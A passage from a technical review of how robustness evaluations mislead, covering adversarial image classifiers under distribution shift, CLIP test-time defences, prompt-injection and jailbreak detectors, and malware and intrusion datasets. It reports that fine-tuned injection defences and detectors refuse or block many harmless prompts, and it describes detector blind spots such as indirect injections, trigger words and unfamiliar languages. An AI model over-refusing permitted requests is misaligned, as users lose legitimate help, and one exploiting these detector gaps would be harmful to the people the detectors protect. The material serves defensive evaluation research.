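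Methods designed for ordinary distribution shift did not help by themselves. CARD-Deck, which ranked first on RobustBench for corrupted images, had 83.5% clean accuracy under dataset shift but 0.5% robust accuracy. A method that combined adversarial training with a domain generalisation technique reached 26.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.2% for adversarial training alone on the same type of network.

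### Three extrapolated ceilings

If a future model reached 100% robust accuracy on the original data and still followed the trend, its robust accuracy under dataset shift would be 66% on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit, 71% on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit, and 43% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that refining existing methods is unlikely to produce high robustness on new data. The best models in their tables reach 71%, 85% and 60% on the original data, so the extrapolation extends 29, 15 and 40 points beyond them.

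A straight line can't hold over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 line gives a negative robust accuracy for any model that scores below about 7% on the original data. Miller and colleagues avoided this by using a probit scale, which stretches both ends of the range until 0% and 100% are infinitely far away. Their fits for clean accuracy were much more precise on this scale. The probit scale also removes the ceiling, because any rising line on it reaches 100% on shifted data when the original score reaches 100%.

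Drawing both kinds of line through the strongest and weakest models in the main CIFAR-10 table shows how much this matters. For a model that scores 57% on the original data, the two predictions differ by less than a point. They are 51% and 53% for a model at 80%, 58% and 66% at 90%, and 64% and 88% at 99%. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to the next ten points of progress, but the 66% depends mostly on the choice of scale.

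The fit also depends on which models are included. Li and colleagues trained nearly three-quarters of the 706 models themselves, and these are generally weaker than the published ones and more alike in how they were trained. When they removed the weaker models, the fit became considerably worse for noise, fog, frost, contrast and artistic renderings. Future models will probably resemble the strong published ones, for which the trend is less reliable under these shifts.

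The extrapolation also assumes that nobody invents a different kind of method. The ceilings apply only to the techniques in the collection, assuming they keep improving in the same way. The gains against unseen attacks, if genuine, show that a method can far exceed the trend, but so far no method has made a comparable gain on new images.

Averaging over five severities can also hide failures, because a model that copes with one severity may fail at the next. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong et al., 2023) added ten increasing levels of noise to MNIST digits and trained networks on the original images and those at the lowest noise level. An ordinary ResNet-50 chosen for its performance at level four had a clean accuracy of 97% at that level, 84% at level five and 55% at level six. These networks weren't attacked, but robust accuracy is unlikely to be steadier, since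 it can't exceed clean accuracy.

### Training on several domains

The models in OODRobustBench learned from a single source of images. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models on several domains and tested them on one they had held out, much as one can hold out a whole dataset of prompts. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, so a network might train on three of these domains and be tested on the fourth. Another, Camelyon17, is a medical dataset for finding tumours in images of tissue, and they trained on images from four hospitals and tested on images from another. They concluded that robustness generalises to unseen domains.

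The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, attacked by AutoAttack with an ε of 2/255.

| Dataset | Clean, training domains | Clean, unseen domain | Robust, training domains | Robust, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 79.7% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
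| Camelyon17 | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

Robust accuracy falls by 12 to 49 points, with an average of 24, about the same as in OODRobustBench. The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they use different baselines. Alhamoud and colleagues compare a defended network with an undefended one, which had a robust accuracy below 0.5% in every unseen domain. By that standard, most of the protection carried over. OODRobustBench compares a model's score on new data with its score on the original data, and these networks also lost a good deal of robustness when measured that way.

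The methods also ranked the same in both sets of experiments. TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, gave higher robust accuracy than the simpler form in the training domains of all five datasets and in all five unseen domains.

It is less clear whether training on several domains helps. Alhamoud and colleagues' networks kept between 65% and 80% of their robustness on four of the datasets, compared with 63% for the leading CIFAR-10 model. But their networks were pretrained on ImageNet and attacked with an ε only a quarter as large. Isolating the effect of the extra domains would require training the same network once on a single domain and once on several, with the same number of images and the same attack.

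TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, is a clear exception to the optimistic conclusion. Robust accuracy at a new location was 4%, and adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy there from 44% to 28%.

At the new hospital, clean accuracy fell by only 4 points while robust accuracy fell by 22. A hospital that tested the model only on its own unaltered images would see little sign of the drop in robust accuracy. Results for one type of network may also not generalise to others on this dataset. Miller and colleagues found that Camelyon17 did not follow their linear trend, and that models with 95% clean accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from 50% to 95% at a new one.

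Alhamoud and colleagues also tested certified robustness, using randomised smoothing. This method classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with an L2 size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and p at 90%, R is 0.64. Since each new image needs its own certificate, the question is how large R will be in a new domain.

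On PACS, the average R for changes to pixels was only about 6% smaller in the unseen domain. Alhamoud and colleagues describe this as an average over correctly classified images, so it would leave out the additional images that the network misclassifies in the new domain. On Camelyon17, the loss of certified accuracy was four times as large as on PACS. A standard measure of visual similarity did not predict the losses. Photographs were the domain least similar to the other three in PACS, yet certified robustness carried over to them best.

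### Certificates of accuracy under a bounded shift

Randomised smoothing can also produce a guarantee about a whole distribution. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, limit the Wasserstein distance between the original distribution D and the shifted one D̃. This is the average distance by which one has to change the images to turn D into D̃, if one matches them up as economically as possible. The classifier applies a random alteration to each input before classifying it. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε and the random alterations are Gaussian, then

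$$\big|\text{accuracy on }D-\text{accuracy on }\tilde D\big|\;\le\;\psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

The proof uses the fact that when an image changes slightly, most random versions of the new image could also have come from the old one. The classifier's chance of being right can therefore differ by at most ψ of the distance between the two images. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ over many distances is at most ψ of the average distance, so averaging over all pairs of images gives the bound for the distribution.

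Kumar and colleagues measure colour changes on a scale where 1 means doubling the strength of one colour channel. If a classifier randomises colours with σ equal to 1 and a new camera records red 15% more strongly, a distance of 0.2, accuracy can fall by at most 8 points. If the camera doubled the red, the bound would be 38 points. A different random alteration, which keeps one colour channel and discards the other two, gave a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. The guarantee holds because rescaling each image to a fixed maximum brightness cancels any change in the strength of the remaining channel.

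These guarantees need no assumptions about the network, but they cover only the shift that the distance describes. In the colour example, every new image must be a recoloured version of an original one. A new photograph of a sign, an image with added snow or a slide stained by a different hospital's method is infinitely far from the originals on that scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing for it. The labels must also stay the same, so the guarantees do not cover a change in how common each class is.

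The same theorem covers adversarial attacks if the distance is the L2 size of the change. The limit then applies to the average change across images, so an attacker can leave images that are hard to attack unchanged and alter the rest more. This threat model is more realistic in some respects, but the theorem guarantees only average accuracy, not accuracy on any particular class.

### Vision-language models on many datasets

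The OODRobustBench project page still describes the same 23 dataset shifts and six unseen attacks, all for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Many recent defences are for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text descriptions. CLIP can classify images from a new dataset without further training by comparing each image with the class names, so it is easy to test one defence on many datasets.

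Training on broad data does not remove the problem of distribution shift. In their work on degrees of shift, Li and colleagues found that CLIP models adapted to a new task could reach nearly perfect accuracy on it. Under a mild shift of a kind rare in CLIP's original training data, however, these models could lose more accuracy than models trained from scratch.

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) compares defences on 12 datasets, including pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images. The defence it proposes works while the model is in use, without retraining. It adds weak and then stronger noise to an image and measures the relative increase in how far CLIP's internal features move, which tends to be larger for attacked images. The defence uses this increase to choose a noise level, averages the features of ten noisy copies, and moves the image's features past that average.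 It does not change images that show few signs of an attack.

The table gives average accuracy over the 12 datasets under a ten-step PGD attack. PMG-AFT is a form of adversarial training, and the other three defences correct features when the model is in use.

| Defence | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
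| PMG-AFT | 45.7% | 30.7% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

ReACT-CLIP's figures can't be true robust accuracies, although they appear to show that it solves the problem at every ε. An attacker with a limit of 4/255 can make any change that a limit of 1/255 allows, so robust accuracy can't rise with ε, but the reported accuracy rises from 58.5% to 61.0%. AOM's reported accuracy is higher under the weakest attack than on unaltered images, which is also impossible for a true robust accuracy because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

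Malik and colleagues computed the attacks against CLIP without any of these corrections, assuming an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They also report results with AutoAttack, under the same assumption. The figures therefore show how well the defence repairs images made to fool undefended CLIP. An adaptive attack that accounted for the noise and the correction could give much lower figures. Because this defence is randomised, both RobustBench and OODRobustBench would exclude it.

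The evidence about new data is also weaker than the number of datasets suggests. Malik and colleagues tuned the noise levels on Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets, but kept the same settings for the other 11. Averaged over ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy was between 41% and 43% under attack, compared with 46% on clean images. These averages combine the original dataset with the shifted versions, so they do not show how much accuracy the defence loses when the images change.

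## Dataset shortcuts: detectors of malicious prompts

Each dataset of prompts tends to have an obvious style. One holds office emails, another general-knowledge questions, and a third nothing but attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. Developers of malicious-prompt detectors often pool many such datasets, then test on prompts they set aside from the same pool. A detector can do very well on that test just by recognising which dataset each prompt came from.

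### How the source gives away the label

Let d be the dataset that a prompt x came from. The probability that x is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,P(\text{malicious}\mid x,d)$$

If every dataset contains only one class, the last factor is always 0 or 1, and the sum reduces to the probability that x came from one of the malicious datasets. A detector that identifies the source perfectly then gets a perfect score, whether or not it can recognise an attack. For example, if all the emails in the pool are harmless, the detector can treat an email header as proof that a prompt is harmless, and it would then miss attacks that arrive by email.

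*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, measures how much this matters. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and instructions hidden in emails, code or the output of software tools. Even some of the datasets with both malicious and benign prompts are lopsided, such as BIPIA, the largest, which is 95% malicious.

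### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin's detector needs access to a language model's internal activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reads 4,096 numbers from the final layer at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

The usual test is five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore contributes to both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains on all the datasets but one and scores the prompts in the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same password game, so there were 17 rounds. Fomin then pooled the scores and computed the AUC, which is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign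 one.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

For the smallest model, the two AUCs imply a gap of 16.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of ranking a benign prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one rises 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

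Pooling the scores may account for part of the fall. A different classifier scores each missing dataset, and their scores are not on the same scale. The best cut-off between benign and malicious was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another, so someone installing the detector on a new source of prompts would not know which cut-off to use. But pooling can't explain the whole fall, because the AUC was only 0.655 within BIPIA, where one classifier scored every prompt.

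The losses also vary a lot between datasets. Accuracy on Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, was 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when those prompts were left out. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav dataset, half of which is malicious, and by 1.2 points on SafeGuard. The average fall on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA was still 12.5 points, so single-class datasets explain only part of the loss.

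A drop like this does not always indicate a shortcut. Removing Mosscap and its companion also removes every example of password extraction, so the detector that caught 79.4% of these attempts had not trained on any. The result for Enron, a collection of office emails, looks more like a shortcut. When trained without Enron, the detector wrongly flagged 17.4% of its emails. The other two collections with many emails, BIPIA and LLMail, consist almost entirely of attacks, so without Enron, an email is good evidence of an attack in the training data.

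The test can also be too lenient when datasets are similar. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and the detector caught 71.1% of them when Fomin left out one dataset at a time from training, but only 44.6% when he left out both. A detector that works with one language model may also fail with another. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of tools, the detector caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

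### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% of the time using the model's raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

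This result establishes that shortcuts are available, but not that the detector uses them. A request for a password, for instance, is easy to trace to Mosscap because of the attack it contains. To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared the weight of feature j in a detector trained on everything, w_j, with its weight after training without dataset i:

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

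A feature with an r of about 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A feature with an r below 0.5 loses more than half its weight when one dataset is missing, and Fomin counts it as a shortcut. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 were for Gemma-3-27B. The limit of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the count for Llama would be 7 with a limit of 0.3 and 28 with a limit of 0.7.

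Removing the 14 shortcut features lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin then tried seven remedies, mostly standard methods for making a classifier work on new domains. The first six used Llama-3.1-8B and the last used Gemma-3-27B.

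| Remedy | Change in accuracy on missing datasets |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best reveal the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 points |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 points |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 points |
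| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap, though Fomin did not tune them exhaustively and did not test worst-group training, which concentrates on the groups a model handles worst. The second remedy, deleting the directions that reveal the dataset, was the most informative. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that reveal the dataset must also help to separate malicious prompts from benign ones.

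The paper also compares its detector with released products. When both detectors blocked 0.4% of benign prompts, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect attacks (those hidden in outside content) and Fomin's detector caught 20.5%. The introduction wrongly claims that Fomin's detector leads on these attacks when the two block the same share of benign prompts. Fomin's detector did outperform Llama Guard, another Meta product, catching 60.4% of indirect attacks to Llama Guard's 27.4% when both blocked 3.0% of benign prompts.

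### Position, trigger words and topic

Developers can also defend a language model against prompt injection by fine-tuning it to ignore injected instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, and five separate detectors. It used only harmless prompts, so every refusal counted as an error.

In one experiment, they put two unrelated questions into the same prompt. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

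| Model | Defence | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

This is probably because injected instructions usually come late in the training examples, so position predicts the label. However, some of these refusals may be intended, because StruQ teaches a model to obey one marked field of the prompt and treat another as data. The model should not answer a question in the data field.

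To measure the effect of trigger words, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts from the work that introduced NotInject, each containing three words typical of attacks. ProtectAI's detector blocked 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, and Lakera Guard blocked 58.5% compared with 9.1%. Only these two detectors show the increases of 40 to 50 points that the paper describes as general. Prompt Guard 2's block rate rose from 7.4% to 11.5%, and the fine-tuned models' refusal rates on these prompts were at most 12.4 points higher than those of the same models without a defence.

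The ordinary prompts differ from the trigger prompts in more than the trigger words, so a better test is to delete only those words from the trigger prompts. This lowered ProtectAI's rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, but Lakera Guard's only from 58.5% to 47.7%. The trigger words therefore explain most of the increase for ProtectAI but less than a quarter of it for Lakera Guard.

The evidence for a topic effect is weak. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered average accuracy by 9 to 19 points on three question sets far from the defences' training data. They did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, and nearly all these averages match the results of the two-question experiment with both positions combined. For the first question alone, the average drop is 3 to 7 points. The position effect therefore accounts for most of the supposed topic effect.

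### Harmless prompts about security

People who discuss attacks use the same words as attackers. A security trainer may ask why a phrase is dangerous, and a developer may want help with a system prompt, the instructions an application gives its model. If a detector in front of the model flags such a request, the model never reads it. Genuine attacks are also rare in most traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false.

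For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts on such subjects. They wrote 600 themselves, in eight families such as policy discussion and fiction, and took the other 872 from three public collections by filtering for topic. A second person relabelled a sample of 200 without seeing the first labels, and agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the results below.

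The best detector they trained, a fine-tuned DeBERTa text classifier, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector blocked 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts, but 31.4% of the public prompts about security and 48.1% of those that Shire and Kim wrote. The two higher rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they do not show how often the detector would block ordinary users.

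Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The detector wrongly gave 32% of the difficult prompts a score of at least 0.9, so even a threshold of 0.9 would block them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while blocking at most 10% of the public prompts. At that F1, the lowest average blocking rates were between 23% and 28%.

They then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data, in a style similar to the 600 they had written for testing.

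| Detector | Test prompts | Blocked before | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written by Shire and Kim | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | Public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written by Shire and Kim | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | Public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Testing only on the written prompts would have made the problem look solved. The smaller improvement for DistilBERT on public prompts was not statistically significant over five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no clear difference either, so adding more of the same kind is unlikely to help.

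Fomin's experiments suggest a reason. The 419 prompts are in effect another single-class dataset, so a detector can classify them correctly by learning that their style is harmless, without learning to distinguish discussing an attack from attempting one. Shire and Kim did not test this explanation or try adding prompts that resemble the public ones.

The wording of a prompt explains part of the remaining error. DeBERTa blocked 59.1% of the public prompts that assigned the model a role, set up a fictional scene or told it to run something, and 24.7% of the others. The rate also varied by source, from 37.0% for LMSYS chatbot conversations to 18.3% for OpenAssistant and 4.7% for Dolly. The benign training data included reworded prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS, and the test prompts themselves were new. Some difference between sources remained after Shire and Kim controlled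 for wording.

The training set may have made matters worse. A language model had reworded every benign prompt in it, so the detectors may have had no examples of harmless requests in their original wording. This can't be the only cause, because a list of keywords and patterns that needed no training flagged 22.9% of the difficult prompts, although it caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks.

When Shire and Kim tested DistilBERT on new subject matter, it missed attacks and blocked harmless prompts. It caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial prompts but only 43.5% in programming prompts. It also blocked 25% of harmless legal prompts, although this figure varied widely between training runs. Neither problem is visible in the average over the four fields.

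### Rankings that change with the test set

Choosing a detector from a published ranking is risky because the order can reverse on another test set. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a range of detectors on the same 694 prompts and compared them on four test sets. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign prompts.

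| Source of attacks | Source of benign prompts | Best detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Same as in training | RoBERTa | 0.954 |
| HarmBench | Alpaca | DeBERTa | 0.753 |
| r1char9 | NotInject | Word counts | 0.808 |
| Qualifire | Qualifire | Sentence embeddings with hand-written rules | 0.730 |

The simplest detector counts words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rare ones. It came last on the first two test sets, with 0.595 and 0.496, and first on the third. Adding hand-made indicators for typical attack phrases raised its score on familiar prompts from 0.595 to 0.642, but lowered it on the NotInject set from 0.808 to 0.621, because NotInject's harmless prompts contain these phrases too.

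Some of the leads are too small to mean much. DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by half a point on the second test set, but its own score varied by about four points between training samples. In the second and third test sets, all the attacks come from one source and all the benign prompts from another, so any difference in style between the sources can raise or lower a detector's score, regardless of how well it recognises attacks.

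All four studies include ProtectAI's detector, which its developers had already trained, so differences between its results do not come from retraining. The table shows how often it blocked harmless prompts in three of the studies.

| Study | Harmless prompts | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *When Benchmarks Lie* | Emails, instructions and general questions | 4.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Ordinary prompts from two safety datasets | 13.8% |
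| Shire and Kim | Prompts about security | 21.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Prompts with three trigger words | 53.9% |

Its success against attacks varied just as much. It caught 85.8% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test set but only 8.0% of Fomin's indirect injections. Akinrele and Gowda, who ran it as part of the LLM Guard toolkit, measured a macro-F1 of 0.724 on Qualifire, almost as high as their own best detector's. On NotInject it scored 0.454. When they set its threshold to block no more than 5% of the NotInject prompts, it caught 0.3% of the attacks.

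### Less common languages

Prompts in less common languages are typical rare cases. PIDS-Bench contains only English prompts, and Akinrele and Gowda's rules for catching attempts to override instructions cover English and German.

Fomin's benchmark includes one multilingual collection, with 1,034 jailbreak prompts. A detector trained without this collection caught 55.8% of those prompts using Llama-3.1-8B. Using Llama-3.3-70B, it caught 50.2% or 77.5%, depending on which layer supplied the activations. These figures combine all the languages in the collection, so they don't measure how well the detector works for individual languages such as Swahili or Khmer.

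The detector may also misclassify harmless prompts in these languages as malicious. Fomin lists the features that contributed most to the detector's score for one jailbreak prompt. Two of them, labelled "Non-English/encoding" and "Multilingual", push the score towards malicious. The labels may be inaccurate, because they only summarise the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and the prompt was in English. But if they are roughly right, the detector treats non-English text as a sign of an attack. The paper does not describe any of its benign sources as multilingual, so this is hard to check with its benchmark.

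Adding languages to a test set in proportion to their use would leave too few prompts in rare languages to estimate an error rate for each. In a test set the size of PIDS-Bench's main one, which has 3,918 prompts, a language that accounted for one prompt in 2,000 would appear about twice.

### New data and adaptive attackers

None of these experiments involved an attacker who adapted to the detector under test. The attackers in the LLMail contest were trying to defeat other defences, so their emails test Fomin's detector only on prompts from a new source. Shire and Kim's three trained detectors caught 97% to 99% of attacks disguised with altered characters, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise.

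A good result in leave-one-dataset-out testing is therefore no evidence that a detector would withstand an adaptive attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that adaptive attacks have defeated published defences, including twelve that Nasr and colleagues examined in 2025.

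## Sampling bias: malware and network intrusion detection

Researchers who build malware and network intrusion detectors ran into misleading test sets long before anyone needed to filter prompts. Attacks are usually a small minority of what these detectors examine, and both the attacks and the harmless inputs change from year to year. Many standard datasets don't reflect the rarity of attacks or these changes over time.

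### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. It depends on the detection rate (TPR, the share of malicious inputs the detector catches), the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags) and the base rate π, the share of inputs that are malicious in actual use:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

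The table shows what happens to a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs.

| Malicious share of inputs | Attacks caught per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 91.7% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |

In the last row, ten out of eleven alarms are false, so the people checking them will probably stop. A benchmark with classes of equal size covers only the case in the first row.

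Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still wrongly flagged about one benign input in a hundred, and very few achieved one in a thousand. Even at that lower rate, half the alarms would be false if 0.1% of inputs were malicious. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) classes the fallacy as an error of interpretation, because someone can choose a suitable measure and report it correctly but still misinterpret it by ignoring the base rate.

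A balanced test can also make a harmful trade-off look like an improvement. Suppose a defence raises the detection rate for disguised attacks from 50% to 90% but also raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. On a balanced test, accuracy under attack rises from 74.5% to 94%. But if one input in a thousand is malicious, the defence catches 400 more attacks per million inputs and produces about 10,000 more false alarms.

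### Class ratios and dates

Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors had reached 0.99. To check whether the problem was solved, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Their paper, *TESSERACT*, identified two faults in the usual experiments.

Spatial bias means that the test set contains an unrealistic share of malware. Estimates of the share among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, but MaMaDroid's best published result came from a test set that was 86% malware. Temporal bias means that the training data include information that would not have been available when the test apps appeared. If a researcher splits the apps at random, some training apps are newer than some test apps, and the detector can learn from later variants of the malware it has to find.

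The table gives F1 scores for experiments in which the training and test data contain the same share of malware. The split by date uses apps from 2014 for training and apps from 2015 and 2016 for testing.

| Share of malware | Split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Random | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% | By date | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10% | Random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | By date | 0.58 | 0.32 |

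A program that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.95 if 90% of the apps were malware, but only 0.18 if 10% were. The unrealistic 90% ratio therefore hides almost all of the decline in the detectors' performance over time.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints. Every training app must be older than every test app. Within each test period, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in actual use, although developers may choose a different share for training.

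The second constraint prevents a shortcut like those in prompt datasets. If all the malware predates a new Android function, a detector can treat any app that uses the function as harmless. Breaking this constraint raised MaMaDroid's F1 from 0.32 to 0.65.

They also introduced a measure called area under time (AUT), which averages a score f over N successive test periods:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 f_1+f_2+\dots+f_{N-1}+\tfrac12 f_N}{N-1}$$

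Here f₁ is the score in the first period and f_N the score in the last, and these two count half as much as the others. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, and so does a steady 0.7, so the measure does not show how fast a detector decays. Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network, although MaMaDroid had ranked first on the published scores.

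Later work has extended these corrections. In an extended *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and again found that performance could fall by up to 50% once they removed the biases. Drift was weaker for Windows programs and PDF files.

Even the corrected tests leave out difficult cases. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three engines, about 13% of the collection they sampled from, although a detector in use has to classify those too.

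### Drift in recent malware

Detectors still decay quickly on current data. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the same constraints to 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, a tenth of them malware. Seven detectors had a mean F1 of 0.80 in the first month after training, but a mean AUT of only 0.27 over three years. First-month F1 was a poor guide to later performance. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) started with the highest F1, 0.83, but had the lowest AUT, 0.24. A detector trained by reinforcement learning started with the lowest F1, 0.77, and had the highest AUT, 0.36.

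The measured error rate also depends on how malware is defined. McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. When they raised the threshold to four, the share of 2022 malware that detectors misclassified fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, because malware that more engines flag is easier to detect.

New kinds of malware appear constantly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) uses a Windows collection from 2024 in which between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families were new compared with the month before. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 1,380 malware families and 150,000 "singleton" samples. If each singleton is the only one of its kind, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 40% of further malware from the same mixture would be of a new kind. That is probably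 too high, since some singletons may belong to families that nobody has identified. About 37% of LAMDA's apps are malware, so using it to estimate precision in practice requires first correcting the ratio of malware to benign apps.

Switching to a different type of feature may not avoid drift. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors also agreed less over time across several types of data about the same apps.

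### Errors in the intrusion datasets

Network intrusion detectors usually classify flows, which summarise connections between two machines by features such as duration and the number of packets in each direction. One of the most popular datasets, CICIDS2017, contains flows from 40 hours of traffic over five days. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists errors that users have reported in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, including duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and attacks using outdated tools.

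Many of the problems come from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the recorded packets into flows. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), it miscalculated features, duplicated some of them and identified protocols wrongly. The traffic was also artificial, since the creators simulated the activity of 25 users.

Other researchers have released corrected versions, but these still need cleaning. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed 384,774 of the 2,099,971 flows (18%) in one corrected version. All but 28 were exact duplicates of another flow with the same label. The remaining 28 had the same features as a flow with a different label, so no detector could have classified both correctly.

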